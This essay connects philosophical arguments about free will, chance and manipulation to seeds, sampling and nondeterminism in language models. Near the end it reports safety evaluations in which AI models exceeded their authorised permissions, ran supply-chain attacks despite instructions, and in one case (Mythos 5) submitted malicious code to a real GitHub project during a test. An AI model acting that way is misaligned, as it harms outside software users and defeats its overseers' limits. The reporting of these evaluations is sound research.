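McCall and Lowe (2005), in *Indeterminist Free Will*, argue that Alice seems to be at the mercy of chance because van Inwagen concentrates all the indeterminism in one sudden event. They replace her with Jane, who takes her time choosing between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Colorado. She reads brochures, compares prices, and leans one way and then the other, always for a reason. A photograph of the Grand Canyon attracts her to Colorado, until she finds that renting a beach house costs less than two weeks of trail riding.

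Jane has to judge how much a beach house or a beautiful view matters to her, because her reasons don't come with fixed weights. Her judgment might come out slightly differently if God replayed the deliberation. McCall and Lowe suppose that a thousand replays produce 452 decisions for Hawaii and 548 for Colorado. They deny that any of these decisions is due to chance, because in every replay Jane reaches her decision by steps she could justify to a friend. Adding a random event to Alice's story, such as whether she thinks of a good reason to lie, wouldn't be enough. They think the deliberation as a whole has to be an indeterministic process under Jane's control.

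Neil Levy objected that this only moves the luck to the weights. Suppose two replays are identical until Jane considers the beach house, and she then gives it slightly more weight in one than in the other. Her reasons for caring about it are the same in both, so they don't explain the difference. *The Determinists Have Run Out of Luck* (McCall and Lowe, 2008) replies that Levy counts a reason as decisive only if it makes the choice inevitable, which no libertarian should accept. On the paper's account, a reason is decisive if it is the one Jane acts on. The paper gives the real example of a surprising 2005 decision by the Supreme Court of Canada about private health insurance. The decision could have gone the other way, but it would be absurd to say that the judges reached it by luck.

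The judges' reasons explain their ruling, and McCall and Lowe are right that an undetermined decision can be rational whichever way it goes. But if exact replays of the judges' deliberations produced the opposite ruling about half the time, the losing side could reasonably feel unlucky. Spreading the indeterminism over several days, or over hundreds of small judgments, doesn't remove this complaint. But it makes Jane harder to compare to someone tossing a coin, because she can correct a hasty judgment before she decides.

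In *Chance, Choice, and Control*, Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell (2025) also blame the luck objection on a mistaken picture of decision-making. They argue that physics and neuroscience give libertarians good reason to reject the objection's assumptions about indeterminacy and how decisions come about. On their model, prior conditions do not fully determine an act, but the agent still controls it. In a related paper, *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, the cosmologist George Ellis and Mitchell (2025) take the position that the universe is not deterministic.

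Thomas Clark argues in *The Disutility of Indeterminism* that indeterminism serves no useful purpose in Potter and Mitchell's account. On his reading, an agent gains control only because something constrains microscopic indeterminism. He also argues that a choice belongs to someone because it comes from her character, desires and deliberation. He sees no value in a power to choose differently while all of these stay the same, since it would only separate her from her choice.

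Clark assumes that to control a choice, an agent has to make it inevitable, which Potter and Mitchell deny. His point about constraint is harder to answer. Suppose Alice judges that she ought to tell the truth, and her brain suppresses enough noise to reduce the chance that she lies from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. She now has more control over her choice, even though the choice is less open. Potter and Mitchell can say that some openness is necessary, because if microscopic events had already settled everything, there would be nothing left for Alice to settle. This reply requires that Alice as a whole can make a difference that the microscopic events don't already make, and indeterminism alone doesn't guarantee that.

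Mitchell worries that people can't be free if physics determines what they will do. The philosopher Philip Goff replies in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* that he would be no freer if physics fixed a 90 per cent chance that he waters his houseplant. If watering it is really up to him, he argues, physics can't settle how likely he is to do it. This seems exaggerated for a single occasion, since he can still choose not to water the plant. But if free acts have no odds, as Vicens's view allows, the rollback argument lacks a premise it needs.

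### Free acts without odds

Buchak objects to step 1 of the argument, which most of van Inwagen's critics had accepted. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of lies to settle down because of the law of large numbers. Under this law, if an event has the same probability in each of many independent trials, its frequency will very probably be close to that probability. We can apply the law to a biased coin because we assume that the coin has a definite chance of landing heads. Van Inwagen can't assume that Alice has a definite chance of lying, since that is what he is trying to prove.

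Without that assumption, Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would be 10 per cent after 10 replays, 91 per cent after 100 and about 9 per cent after 1,000, and it would keep swinging between roughly one eleventh and ten elevenths. Buchak says that nothing in van Inwagen's story makes such a series unlikely, and nobody could run the experiment to find out.

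In *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, Schlosser disputes Buchak's verdict on the thought experiment. Her series looks odd because every replay starts with the same Alice and the same reasons, so 900 truths after 90 lies would normally suggest that something had changed. Buchak can answer that it looks odd only to someone who already expects Alice to behave like a coin. Buchak has shown that the argument rests on an undefended assumption, but not that the assumption is false.

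Buchak calls people who accept step 3 chance-incompatibilists. They think that no act with a definite chance beforehand can be free. Her reply lets them believe in free will, as long as free acts don't have such chances. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling back the Rollback Argument*, raise a similar problem for agent-causal theories that give agents a special control over their choices and also give the choices objective probabilities. They argue that if choices have such probabilities, agents can't have the kind of control that keeps free acts from being a matter of chance.

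Buchak thinks it is an open question whether physics allows acts that have no probability. She borrows Alan Hájek's argument that quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result if somebody makes a certain measurement, but not the probability that the person makes it. She accepts that this is less help to a libertarian who thinks a decision is just an event among particles, because physics would then be expected to give the decision a probability, at least under some conditions.

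If free acts have no chances, Diana again has no odds to set. Buchak also considers a case in which Alice's lie has no chance of its own, but would have a chance of 0.3 if Mary freely did a certain thing. Buchak presumes that a chance-incompatibilist will say that Alice isn't free, or at least not if Mary does it. Diana's making of the zygote could be an act like Mary's. If it gives Ernie a 0.9 chance of keeping the wallet, then for a chance-incompatibilist he isn't free, whether he keeps it or hands it in. On this view, a designer who sets the odds of a choice, even at 0.5, takes away the agent's freedom to make it.

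This is a strange result if Diana can come close to setting the odds. Suppose her design ensures only that Ernie's chance of keeping the wallet is between 0.899 and 0.901, and no further fact makes it more exact. His choice has no definite chance, so he passes the test, although Diana can predict and influence him almost exactly as well as before. A chance-incompatibilist would have to say either that this tiny vagueness makes Ernie free or that a free act can't have even approximate odds. The second view seems to rule out free acts that a person's character makes likely, yet people do seem to act in character freely.

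### Brown and the eggs

In *How to Manipulate an Incompatibilistically Free Agent* (2012), Roger Clarke turns an idea similar to van Inwagen's thought experiment about replaying Alice's choice into a method of manipulation. He aims to describe someone who is manipulated indirectly and still meets libertarian conditions for freedom. As Cyr summarises the case, a mad scientist called Brown wants Smith to buy eggs from caged hens rather than organic ones, which cost a little more. If she picks the organic eggs, he erases her memory of the choice and makes her choose again, until she picks the caged-hen eggs. Clarke thinks that Smith chooses freely by libertarian standards each time, but that she isn't responsible for her final choice, because Brown manipulated her into making it.

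Suppose Smith has a 0.2 chance of picking the caged-hen eggs on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that she picks them at least once in *n* runs is

1 − 0.8^*n*.

The chance that Smith chooses the bad eggs at least once is 20 per cent for one run, 67 per cent for five, 89 per cent for ten and about 99 per cent for twenty. Cyr points out that she could choose the organic eggs every time, since the chance of her doing so, 0.8^*n* for *n* runs, never reaches zero. Clarke's claim that she is "bound to choose the bad eggs eventually" is therefore not strictly true. If Buchak is right that free acts may have no chances, Brown can't rely on the 99 per cent figure either.

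The 99 per cent is the chance that Smith picks the caged-hen eggs at some point in the series. On each run, including the one when she finally picks them, her chance of doing so is 20 per cent. Neal Tognazzini worried about a manipulator who makes an act 99 per cent probable, but Brown doesn't make any of Smith's acts more probable.

Cyr's main objection is that Brown only removes some of Smith's beliefs about what she has done and doesn't influence her values or desires, so there is no reason to deny that she is the source of her choice. If she picks the caged-hen eggs on the first run, Brown has done nothing to bring that about. Cyr doesn't find it obvious that she is any less responsible if she picks them on the second. She is also responsible for having picked the organic eggs before, which may make us less inclined to blame her, but that is a separate matter. Cyr concludes that if the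 case is a problem for libertarians, it is a problem of luck and not of manipulation.

Brown does, however, have considerable control over which eggs Smith takes home, although she is still responsible for choosing them. Similarly, a chairman who calls the same vote every week until it passes has a great deal of control over what the committee decides, even if he never influences anyone's vote, and the members who vote in favour are still responsible for their votes. It would be unfair to judge Smith's character by the eggs she takes home, because even someone who chooses organic eggs four times out of five will almost always end up with non-organic ones when the choice is rerun in this way.

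Brown can get the choice he wants without influencing Smith if he reruns it enough times. If Smith had only a 1 per cent chance of picking the caged-hen eggs, he would need 459 runs to have a 99 per cent chance of success, and if she had a 50 per cent chance, he would need seven. The same arithmetic applies when a person asks a language model the same question until he likes the answer. But Brown can only get a choice that Smith was already capable of making. If she would never buy eggs from caged hens, no number of runs would work, whereas Diana could have designed her to want them. This supports Cyr's view that selecting an outcome is different from controlling the agent who produces it.

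That difference is less clear if the choices Brown keeps go on to change Smith, as Kane's self-forming actions would. Suppose that for years Brown erases every generous choice Smith makes, along with its effects on her, and makes her choose again, but leaves every selfish choice in place. She makes each choice herself, and he never gives her a desire that she didn't already have or acquire through her own choices. But she gradually becomes selfish because he has decided which of her choices may shape her. Cyr's objection no longer applies, since Brown now has a great influence on her values. Smith may still be responsible for each selfish choice, but she seems much less responsible than other selfish people for what she has become, because she also made the choices that would have made her generous.

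## Machines with a random element

Van Inwagen's thought experiment requires God to return Alice to exactly the state she was in before her choice, and Brown can only erase Smith's memory of choosing. With a computer, anyone can restore an earlier state and run the program again. If the program uses random numbers to make some of its choices, the source of those numbers determines whether it can choose differently the second time.

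### Turing's die and the digits of pi

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a digital computer with a random element, which might have an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He reports that people sometimes say such a machine has free will, but writes that he "would not use this phrase" himself. He adds that nobody can normally tell from watching a machine whether it has a random element, because its choices might depend on the digits of pi instead.

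Suppose a machine goes through the digits of pi after the decimal point, turning right when a digit is odd and left when it is even. Since pi begins 3.14159265, the machine goes right, left, right, right, right, left, left, right. Someone who doesn't know the rule would see no pattern in these turns. But a fixed calculation produces the digits, so the machine makes the same turns every time it restarts.

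A number is truly random if nothing that happened earlier settled what it would be. It is pseudo-random if it looks random but a fixed rule produces it from a starting number, called the seed. Unpredictability is different because it depends on who is making the prediction. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the next one, although anyone who had read the program could have worked it out.

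Turing says more about free will in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing 1951), a talk for BBC radio. Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. Turing suggests that our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may have free will but nothing in our behaviour shows it, in which case even a perfect imitation by a machine is a sham. He doesn't know how to decide between these, but he thinks that in either case a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. Its builder could achieve this by connecting it to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but it would be enough if the machine looked random to people who didn't know how it worked.

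Turing allowed that radium might be predictable by some method nobody had found. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explains why this now seems unlikely. In one game, two players who can't communicate each receive a 0 or a 1 at random and reply with a 0 or a 1. They win if their replies differ when both received a 1, and if their replies match in every other case. Any plan they agree on beforehand wins at most 75 per cent of the time. If they share a pair of entangled particles and base their replies on measurements of them, quantum mechanics allows them to win about 85 per cent of the time. Experiments since the 1980s have increasingly confirmed this kind of advantage. So unless the particles signal to each other faster than light, or the seemingly random choices of measurement were correlated with the particles' states all along, nothing determined the results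 before the measurements. A machine can therefore have a truly random element, although its behaviour may look the same with a pseudo-random one.

### Chance in what comes to mind

In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), the compatibilist Daniel Dennett asks where in a decision a libertarian should want the random element to be. He begins with places where it would be useless. He imagines a person answering ten easy questions on a machine with buttons and foot pedals, and for each question a radium device selects which she must use. Anyone can predict her answers, such as that fish swim, even though nobody can predict whether she will give them with a finger or a foot. The result is similar if the device is in her brain and selects which of several hundred identical cans of soup she picks up. A libertarian would not be relieved to learn that a murder was determined and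 only the path of the blow was left to chance.

If chance operated after an agent had finished deliberating, it could make her act against her own judgment. Dennett therefore places it earlier, where it affects which considerations occur to her. In his example, Jones is choosing between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of six considerations, judges that they favour Swarthmore and accepts that job. Then she thinks of a seventh, which would have led her to choose Chicago. If it was undetermined whether the seventh would occur to her in time, her decision was undetermined too. But she would have had good reasons for either choice, because she uses her judgment to select and weigh the considerations that occur to her by chance.

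Dennett thinks this model helps explain why we feel that our decisions are our own. He contrasts long division, where we only follow the rules, with a proof in geometry, where we must choose a promising idea from those that occur to us. On this model, moral education can also make a difference, because it can make some considerations more likely to come to mind without guaranteeing that they will.

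Diana could build the wallet-finding Ernie this way, so that he keeps a wallet unless he happens to think of how upset its owner must be. He doesn't choose which thoughts come to him, and once they have come he can make only one decision, just as when the thought of his unpaid rent settled the matter. Kane would not accept this as a self-forming action, because Ernie never has both options open to him with the same reasons in mind.

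Dennett has a partial answer. Jones also decides when to stop thinking, although she knows that something important might still occur to her. She can take responsibility for that decision even if it turns out badly. Similarly, we might blame Ernie for pocketing the wallet without even thinking about the owner. This is a good reason to hold him responsible, but it would be just as good if his thoughts were determined.

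Dennett notices this difficulty himself. His model needs only a supply of considerations that follows no pattern, and a deterministic process can provide one. Jones's deliberation would be no different if the position of the planets or her breakfast had settled which thoughts would occur to her. Turing recommends a random element in a learning machine for a similar reason. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, a machine can try numbers at random until it reaches 81, without keeping track of those it has tried. Pseudo-random numbers would work here too. Dennett claims only that nobody could detect the difference that true randomness makes, not that this refutes libertarianism.

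### Whether the program could have castled

Dennett develops this idea with chess programs in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) and in a paper with Christopher Taylor. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, a web page that argues against Taylor and Dennett, quotes their claim that indeterminism adds no worthwhile possibilities, opportunities or competences to the universe. Taylor and Dennett point out that a computer's random number generator produces exactly the same sequence each time the computer restarts. But the numbers are so close to truly random that "no ordinary mortals can tell the difference".

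A very simple generator can show what this means for a choice. It multiplies the seed by 21, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits, then repeats this with the result. A seed of 12 gives 59, 46, 73, 40, 47 and so on. The rule is poor because the last digit drops by three each time, or rises by seven when it would go below zero. Dennett remarks that good generators are extraordinarily difficult to design.

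Suppose a chess program rates two moves as equally good: castling, which takes the king to a safer square beside a rook, and a pawn move. The program castles if the next number from the generator is below 40. The seed is 12, so the number is 59, and the program moves the pawn and loses. Could it have castled?

The rules of chess allowed the program to castle, but they would also have allowed castling by a program that had no instructions for it. This program has those instructions, and it had calculated where castling would lead. It would have castled if the seed had been 14, since the next number would then have been 01. Of the 100 possible seeds, 40 lead to castling here. With a seed of 12, however, the program will move the pawn every time, no matter how often somebody restores the position and runs it again.

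Taylor and Dennett judge what a program can do by its results from slightly different starting points. Miessler, in *Daniel Dennett is Wrong About Free Will*, quotes Dennett as saying that nobody can assess an ability by "replaying the tape". This is right about abilities. A programmer who wants to know why one chess program usually beats another will learn little from replaying a single game exactly, and has to let them play many different games. A program that can't castle because of a bug will fail to castle with every seed, unlike one that drew an unlucky number. Replacing the generator with radium wouldn't make the program a better player. Christian List similarly holds that an agent can have alternatives even if the physics underneath allows only one future.

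But people don't always mean this when they say that someone could have done otherwise. A golfer who misses a short putt may insist that he could have holed that very putt, and hearing that he holes most putts like it doesn't satisfy him. We might likewise blame Ernie because he could have handed in this wallet, with exactly the thoughts and feelings he had. A compatibilist will say that a general ability to respond to reasons is enough for blame. The chess program shows that such an ability is consistent with determinism, which most incompatibilists can accept. It doesn't show that the ability is enough for responsibility.

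### A designer who knows the seed

The libertarian has another answer, because Diana is not an ordinary mortal. Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* considers a world where a deterministic rule drives the apparently random variation in evolution. In that world, an intelligent designer with a big enough computer could work out the rule and alter it. Diana could do much the same with Ernie.

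Suppose Ernie lives in a deterministic world and has a good pseudo-random generator in his brain. He keeps a wallet 90 per cent of the time, depending on the next number. If Diana picks a seed blindly, there is about a 12 per cent chance that he will keep all twenty wallets. But she can run the generator before she makes him and reject any seed that wouldn't make him keep them all. On average this will take about eight tries. Even if she wants his choices to look evenly balanced, about one seed in a million will work, and a computer could find one quickly. Language-model software can also start from a seed.

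This Ernie is the original Ernie with a pseudorandom number generator added to his head. Diana knows the generator's seed, so she has deduced everything he will do, and she made him for that reason. Anyone who studied his behaviour would still say that he had a 0.9 chance of stealing. If his choices depend on the decay of radium instead, there is no seed, and Diana again knows only the odds.

The seed may matter because Diana knows it or because it settles what Ernie will do. To separate these possibilities, suppose she uses radium to pick the seed, never looks at it, and then makes Ernie. Her plan has a 12 per cent chance of success, just as it would if each of his choices were truly random. But Ernie has only one possible future from the moment he exists, because the chance event has already happened.

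A libertarian should say that this Ernie is no freer than the original, because he never has an alternative. A philosopher who thinks the original Ernie is unfree because he carries out Diana's plan should think the hidden seed does about as much for his freedom as radium, since in both cases Diana hopes for the thefts but hasn't selected them. So the possibility that a designer knows the seed is a problem for Dennett only if the designer's control is what removes responsibility. If determinism alone removes it, the libertarian doesn't need to mention the designer.

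Aaronson gives an example that counts against drawing the line at true randomness. He imagines an intelligent robot that gets its random numbers from decaying nuclei, and supposes that someone replaces only the nuclei, with a pseudo-random simulation. He finds it hard to believe that this could take away the robot's free will, and it does seem odd that swapping in an indistinguishable component should make such a difference. But nobody in his example chooses the simulation for what it will make the robot do. If an enemy tried thousands of seeds until he found one that led the robot to kill a particular person, he would be to blame for the killing in a way that someone who installed the nuclei would not. Whether the robot would be any less to blame is what people dispute about Ernie.

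### Openness without odds

Aaronson concludes that neither kind of random number gives anyone freedom. If externally knowable statistical laws govern a choice, he thinks the choice has no more to do with free will than the spin of a roulette wheel. He proposes a further kind of openness, which he calls Knightian freedom after the economist Frank Knight. A system has Knightian freedom if nobody could give reliable odds on what it will do. He tends to think that free will requires this freedom. He thinks it also requires that a choice be "willed by you", a condition he leaves outside science.

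Aaronson illustrates the idea with two uncertain events. Almost everyone would give the same probability that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but reasonable people might never agree on the odds that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Some philosophers reply that anyone's willingness to bet reveals a probability, even for alien contact. Aaronson answers that people who do bet can start from different assumptions, and that a rational person may refuse both sides of a bet and might say only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.3.

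The three kinds of openness would limit what Diana can predict in different ways. If Ernie's numbers are pseudo-random, she is uncertain only until she learns the seed. If they are truly random, she can't be certain that any one Ernie will steal, but she can know the odds and rely on getting about 900 thefts from 1,000 Ernies. With Knightian freedom, she couldn't know even the odds. If she knew only that the chance of theft was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, she could expect anywhere from about 200 to 900 thefts, and making more Ernies wouldn't narrow the range.

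However, she couldn't be completely ignorant if Ernie were anything like a real person. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that predicted which of two keys someone would press next, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. He points out that without some predictability, advertisers would have nothing to exploit and nobody would have a stable character. The freedom he has in mind therefore only limits how accurate the odds can be.

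This resembles Vicens's view that free choices have no definite objective probabilities, but Aaronson is concerned with whether anything inside the universe could discover the odds, rather than whether they exist. He suggests that the obstacle may be the microscopic state of the universe at its beginning. If someone knows the quantum state of a thing, she can calculate the odds of anything she might later measure. If she doesn't know it, she can't in general find it out without disturbing it, and by the no-cloning theorem she can't make copies to examine instead. Brains might amplify such unknown details into choices. Aaronson doesn't claim to know that they do, and he remains sceptical of the whole picture. It would fail if brains turned out to be as predictable as computers with random number generators.

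A goddess who knew the state of the whole universe could still calculate the odds of what Ernie would do. A less powerful designer might be able to as well, since someone who prepares a quantum state can know what it is. Ernie would have Knightian freedom only if his choices depended on something Diana had not prepared and could not measure, such as particles that reached him later from far away. Diana would then have less control over him, but he would have no more control over those particles than over a piece of radium. Aaronson suggests that our choices might help to select which microscopic past we have, among many that would have left the same records. If so, the particles would not be simply a matter of luck for Ernie, but this suggestion is far more speculative than the claim that nobody can predict him.

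A digital computer is a poor candidate for this kind of freedom, because its maker can read and copy its state. Any uncertainty that can't be given probabilities would have to come from outside the machine. Aaronson describes a program with a bug that appears only when a certain number is 3456. The programmer can calculate how often the bug will appear if a random number generator supplies the number, but not if a user types it in, because 3456 may be the one number the user cares about.

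## How a language model with fixed weights produces varying output

A language model usually runs on digital computers, so its maker can copy it exactly and ask both copies the same question. The answers will often differ, even though the copies have identical weights, the numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Most of the variation comes from a random draw the software makes each time it adds to the reply.

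### One token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model uses the text so far to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, and adds that token to the end of the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

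A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the version that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives, a token *i* with score *z*ᵢ has the probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and *T* is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. A lower temperature concentrates them on the tokens with the highest scores, and a higher one makes them more even.

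Suppose the text so far is "The best pet for you is a" and, to keep things simple, only three tokens can come next:

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| cat | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| rabbit | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The software makes the draw by generating a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, any number up to 0.67 gives "dog", the next stretch up to 0.91 gives "cat", and the rest gives "rabbit". If the number is 0.70, the reply recommends a cat. At temperature 0.5, "dog" covers everything up to 0.87, so the same number gives "dog". Only the temperature has changed, since the weights, the text and the random number are the same in both cases.

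Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, describe another common setting, top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen amount and discards the others. If the amount is 0.9, "rabbit" is discarded and the probability of "dog" at temperature 1 rises to 0.73, so a draw of 0.70 now gives "dog" at this temperature too. Users can't always change such settings. For example, GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

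Each token that the software draws affects the scores of all later tokens. After recommending a cat rather than a dog, for example, a reply will probably go on to discuss litter trays rather than walks. Even if the most likely token had a 99 per cent chance at every draw, the chance of drawing it every time in a 300-token reply would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Many of the resulting differences are trivial, such as "big" instead of "large", but an early one can reverse the advice, because a reply that begins with "Yes" usually goes on to defend that answer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions without any difference in context to explain them.

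Different words can also lead to the same result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network and told models to break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so it is very unlikely that any two runs matched word for word. A model that works for hours can presumably reach its goal by many routes and correct its mistakes.

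### Where the random numbers come from

The numbers for the draws usually come from a pseudo-random generator, so the same seed, settings and arithmetic will produce the same reply, however unlikely it was. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI lets users set a seed and provides a code that helps them notice when the company has changed its system. OpenAI still promises only "mostly consistent" replies, though.

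When nobody sets a seed, the software can take one from the computer's clock or from the operating system, which collects unpredictable details such as the exact timing of hardware signals. Some processors also have a circuit that turns electrical noise into random digits. Physical chance then enters only once, before the first token, as it did when Diana used radium to choose Ernie's seed. An operator could instead take a new number from the hardware for every token. There would then be no seed to restore, but anyone who had recorded the numbers could reproduce the reply by feeding them in again.

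### Different replies at temperature zero

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score, a method engineers call greedy decoding. No random number is involved, so the reply to the question about pets would always recommend a dog. In practice, replies can still differ. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning about this from the documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

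*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) measures how much a model's output varies at temperature zero. Given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

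These differences start with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Errors like this are usually far too small to matter, but they can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe calls for "sugar, flour, and", and the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny error can put "butter" ahead, which may change the rest of the recipe. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that near-ties are common in reasoning models,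 which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It also finds that greedy replies depend on the type and number of processors.

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues attribute the changes to many parallel processors finishing in an arbitrary order (*Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, 2025). They argue that the chaotic behaviour of deep neural networks then amplifies the small errors, making each run "irrepeatable", like the life of an organism. They suggest that this might be a basis for machines that are agents.

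Thinking Machines Lab rejects the first step of this explanation, because processors normally combine their results in a fixed order when a model calculates its scores. But a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch size. The reply about Feynman can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

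This is strong evidence that such runs are repeatable. Karelin and colleagues accept that deterministic methods exist, but say they are usually slower and might not be practical for the most advanced models. The slowdown so far is moderate. In a test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34 per cent for a later system that also makes replies repeatable at temperatures above zero. Karelin and colleagues also say that randomness has no constructive role if removing it leaves a system's behaviour unaffected. The rounding errors look dispensable by that standard, since the model could still write about Feynman without them.

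Variation caused by server load doesn't depend on indeterminism either. A user can't predict how many other people will be using the server, but an engineer with a record of all the requests could reproduce the reply. Replies can also vary with the format the computer uses to store numbers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes tests in which a small model, TinyLlama, always repeated its replies exactly within a single format, but its replies in two 16-bit formats agreed only 41 per cent of the time.

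Joshi and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't make identical replies their main goal, because a single fixed reply doesn't show what else the model might have written, including rare but dangerous replies. This is a good objection to testing a model only at temperature zero, but it doesn't apply to repeatable arithmetic, which lets a tester draw a thousand varied replies from a thousand seeds and still reproduce each one.

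### What training fixes

Developers influence replies mainly by training the model, which changes the token probabilities. In the first stage, pre-training, the training software processes large amounts of existing text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the software samples replies from the model, a person or a program grades them, and the software adjusts the weights to make the better replies more probable. Keshet's claim in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that training doesn't use sampling is true only of pre-training. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists improvements to both the pre-training data and the grading in reinforcement learning.

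Suppose graders prefer replies that recommend cats, and training raises the score of "cat" from 1 to 2. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 24 to 47 per cent. The probability of "dog" falls from 67 to 47 per cent, although its score hasn't changed. The next reply may still recommend a dog or a rabbit. With exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. Training can therefore make a reply extremely unlikely but can't rule it out, though a setting such as top-p can.

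The developer also can't adjust this probability on its own, because the same weights produce the scores for every other text. Training a model to recommend cats may slightly change what it writes about dogs, or about something unrelated. Diana could give Ernie a 0.9 chance of keeping a wallet, but a developer has to train the model, measure how often it produces the intended behavior, and train it again if the rate is wrong.

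Even when a prompt gives a model little information, the probabilities of the possible next tokens are far from equal. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) finds this in several kinds of model and attributes it to what they have learned, because the inequality can be measured in the scores before any token is drawn.

Chance also affects the weights, because the replies that happen to come up in reinforcement learning influence how the weights change. A developer can control this by fixing the seeds and the arithmetic, and LMSYS reports perfectly reproducible reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B. Rounding can also disrupt this training. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the software that drew the replies and the software that adjusted the weights calculated slightly different probabilities, and the model's grades collapsed partway through training. This didn't happen when the researchers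 made the two calculations identical or corrected for the difference.

### Measuring the odds

To find out how likely a model is to do something, testers run it many times and count how often it does it. OpenAI's page on GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The true chance can be above zero even when the measured rate is zero. If nothing goes wrong in 100 independent runs, the true chance could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

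AISI ranked the two models the other way round in a different test, which simulated tasks where models could attack software outside the scope of their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this behaviour. Both sets of figures can be right, because a model's probability of exceeding its instructions depends on the text it starts from and on everything that happens during the run.

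Developers can also restart a model partway through a run. In July 2026, during a security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed the run repeatedly from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

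Anthropic's replays are much like those that van Inwagen imagined for Alice, but they restore only the text. The software draws new random numbers each time, so the results vary. If Anthropic had also restored the random numbers and the exact arithmetic, every replay would have gone the same way. The 83 per cent figure applies only from the chosen point onwards. If one run in ten reached that point, about 8 per cent of all runs would go on to an attack from there.

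### Who can settle the draw

Anyone who has the weights and knows the seed, the settings and the details of the arithmetic can compute a reply before the user sees it. Someone who can also choose the seed can select the reply, as Diana could select Ernie's thefts by rejecting unsuitable seeds.

A watermarking key can play the same part as a seed. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a company recognise text from its own model. In one method, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to calculate a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. If a token has probability *p*, the software works out

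*r*^(1/*p*)

and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose the numbers are 0.50 for "dog", 0.90 for "cat" and 0.60 for "rabbit". At temperature 1, the results are about 0.35, 0.65 and 0.003, so the reply recommends a cat. Averaged over all the numbers that might have come up, each token still wins exactly as often as its probability requires. A reader without the key notices nothing unusual, but someone with the key can recalculate the numbers for the tokens in a text and see that they are too often close to 1.

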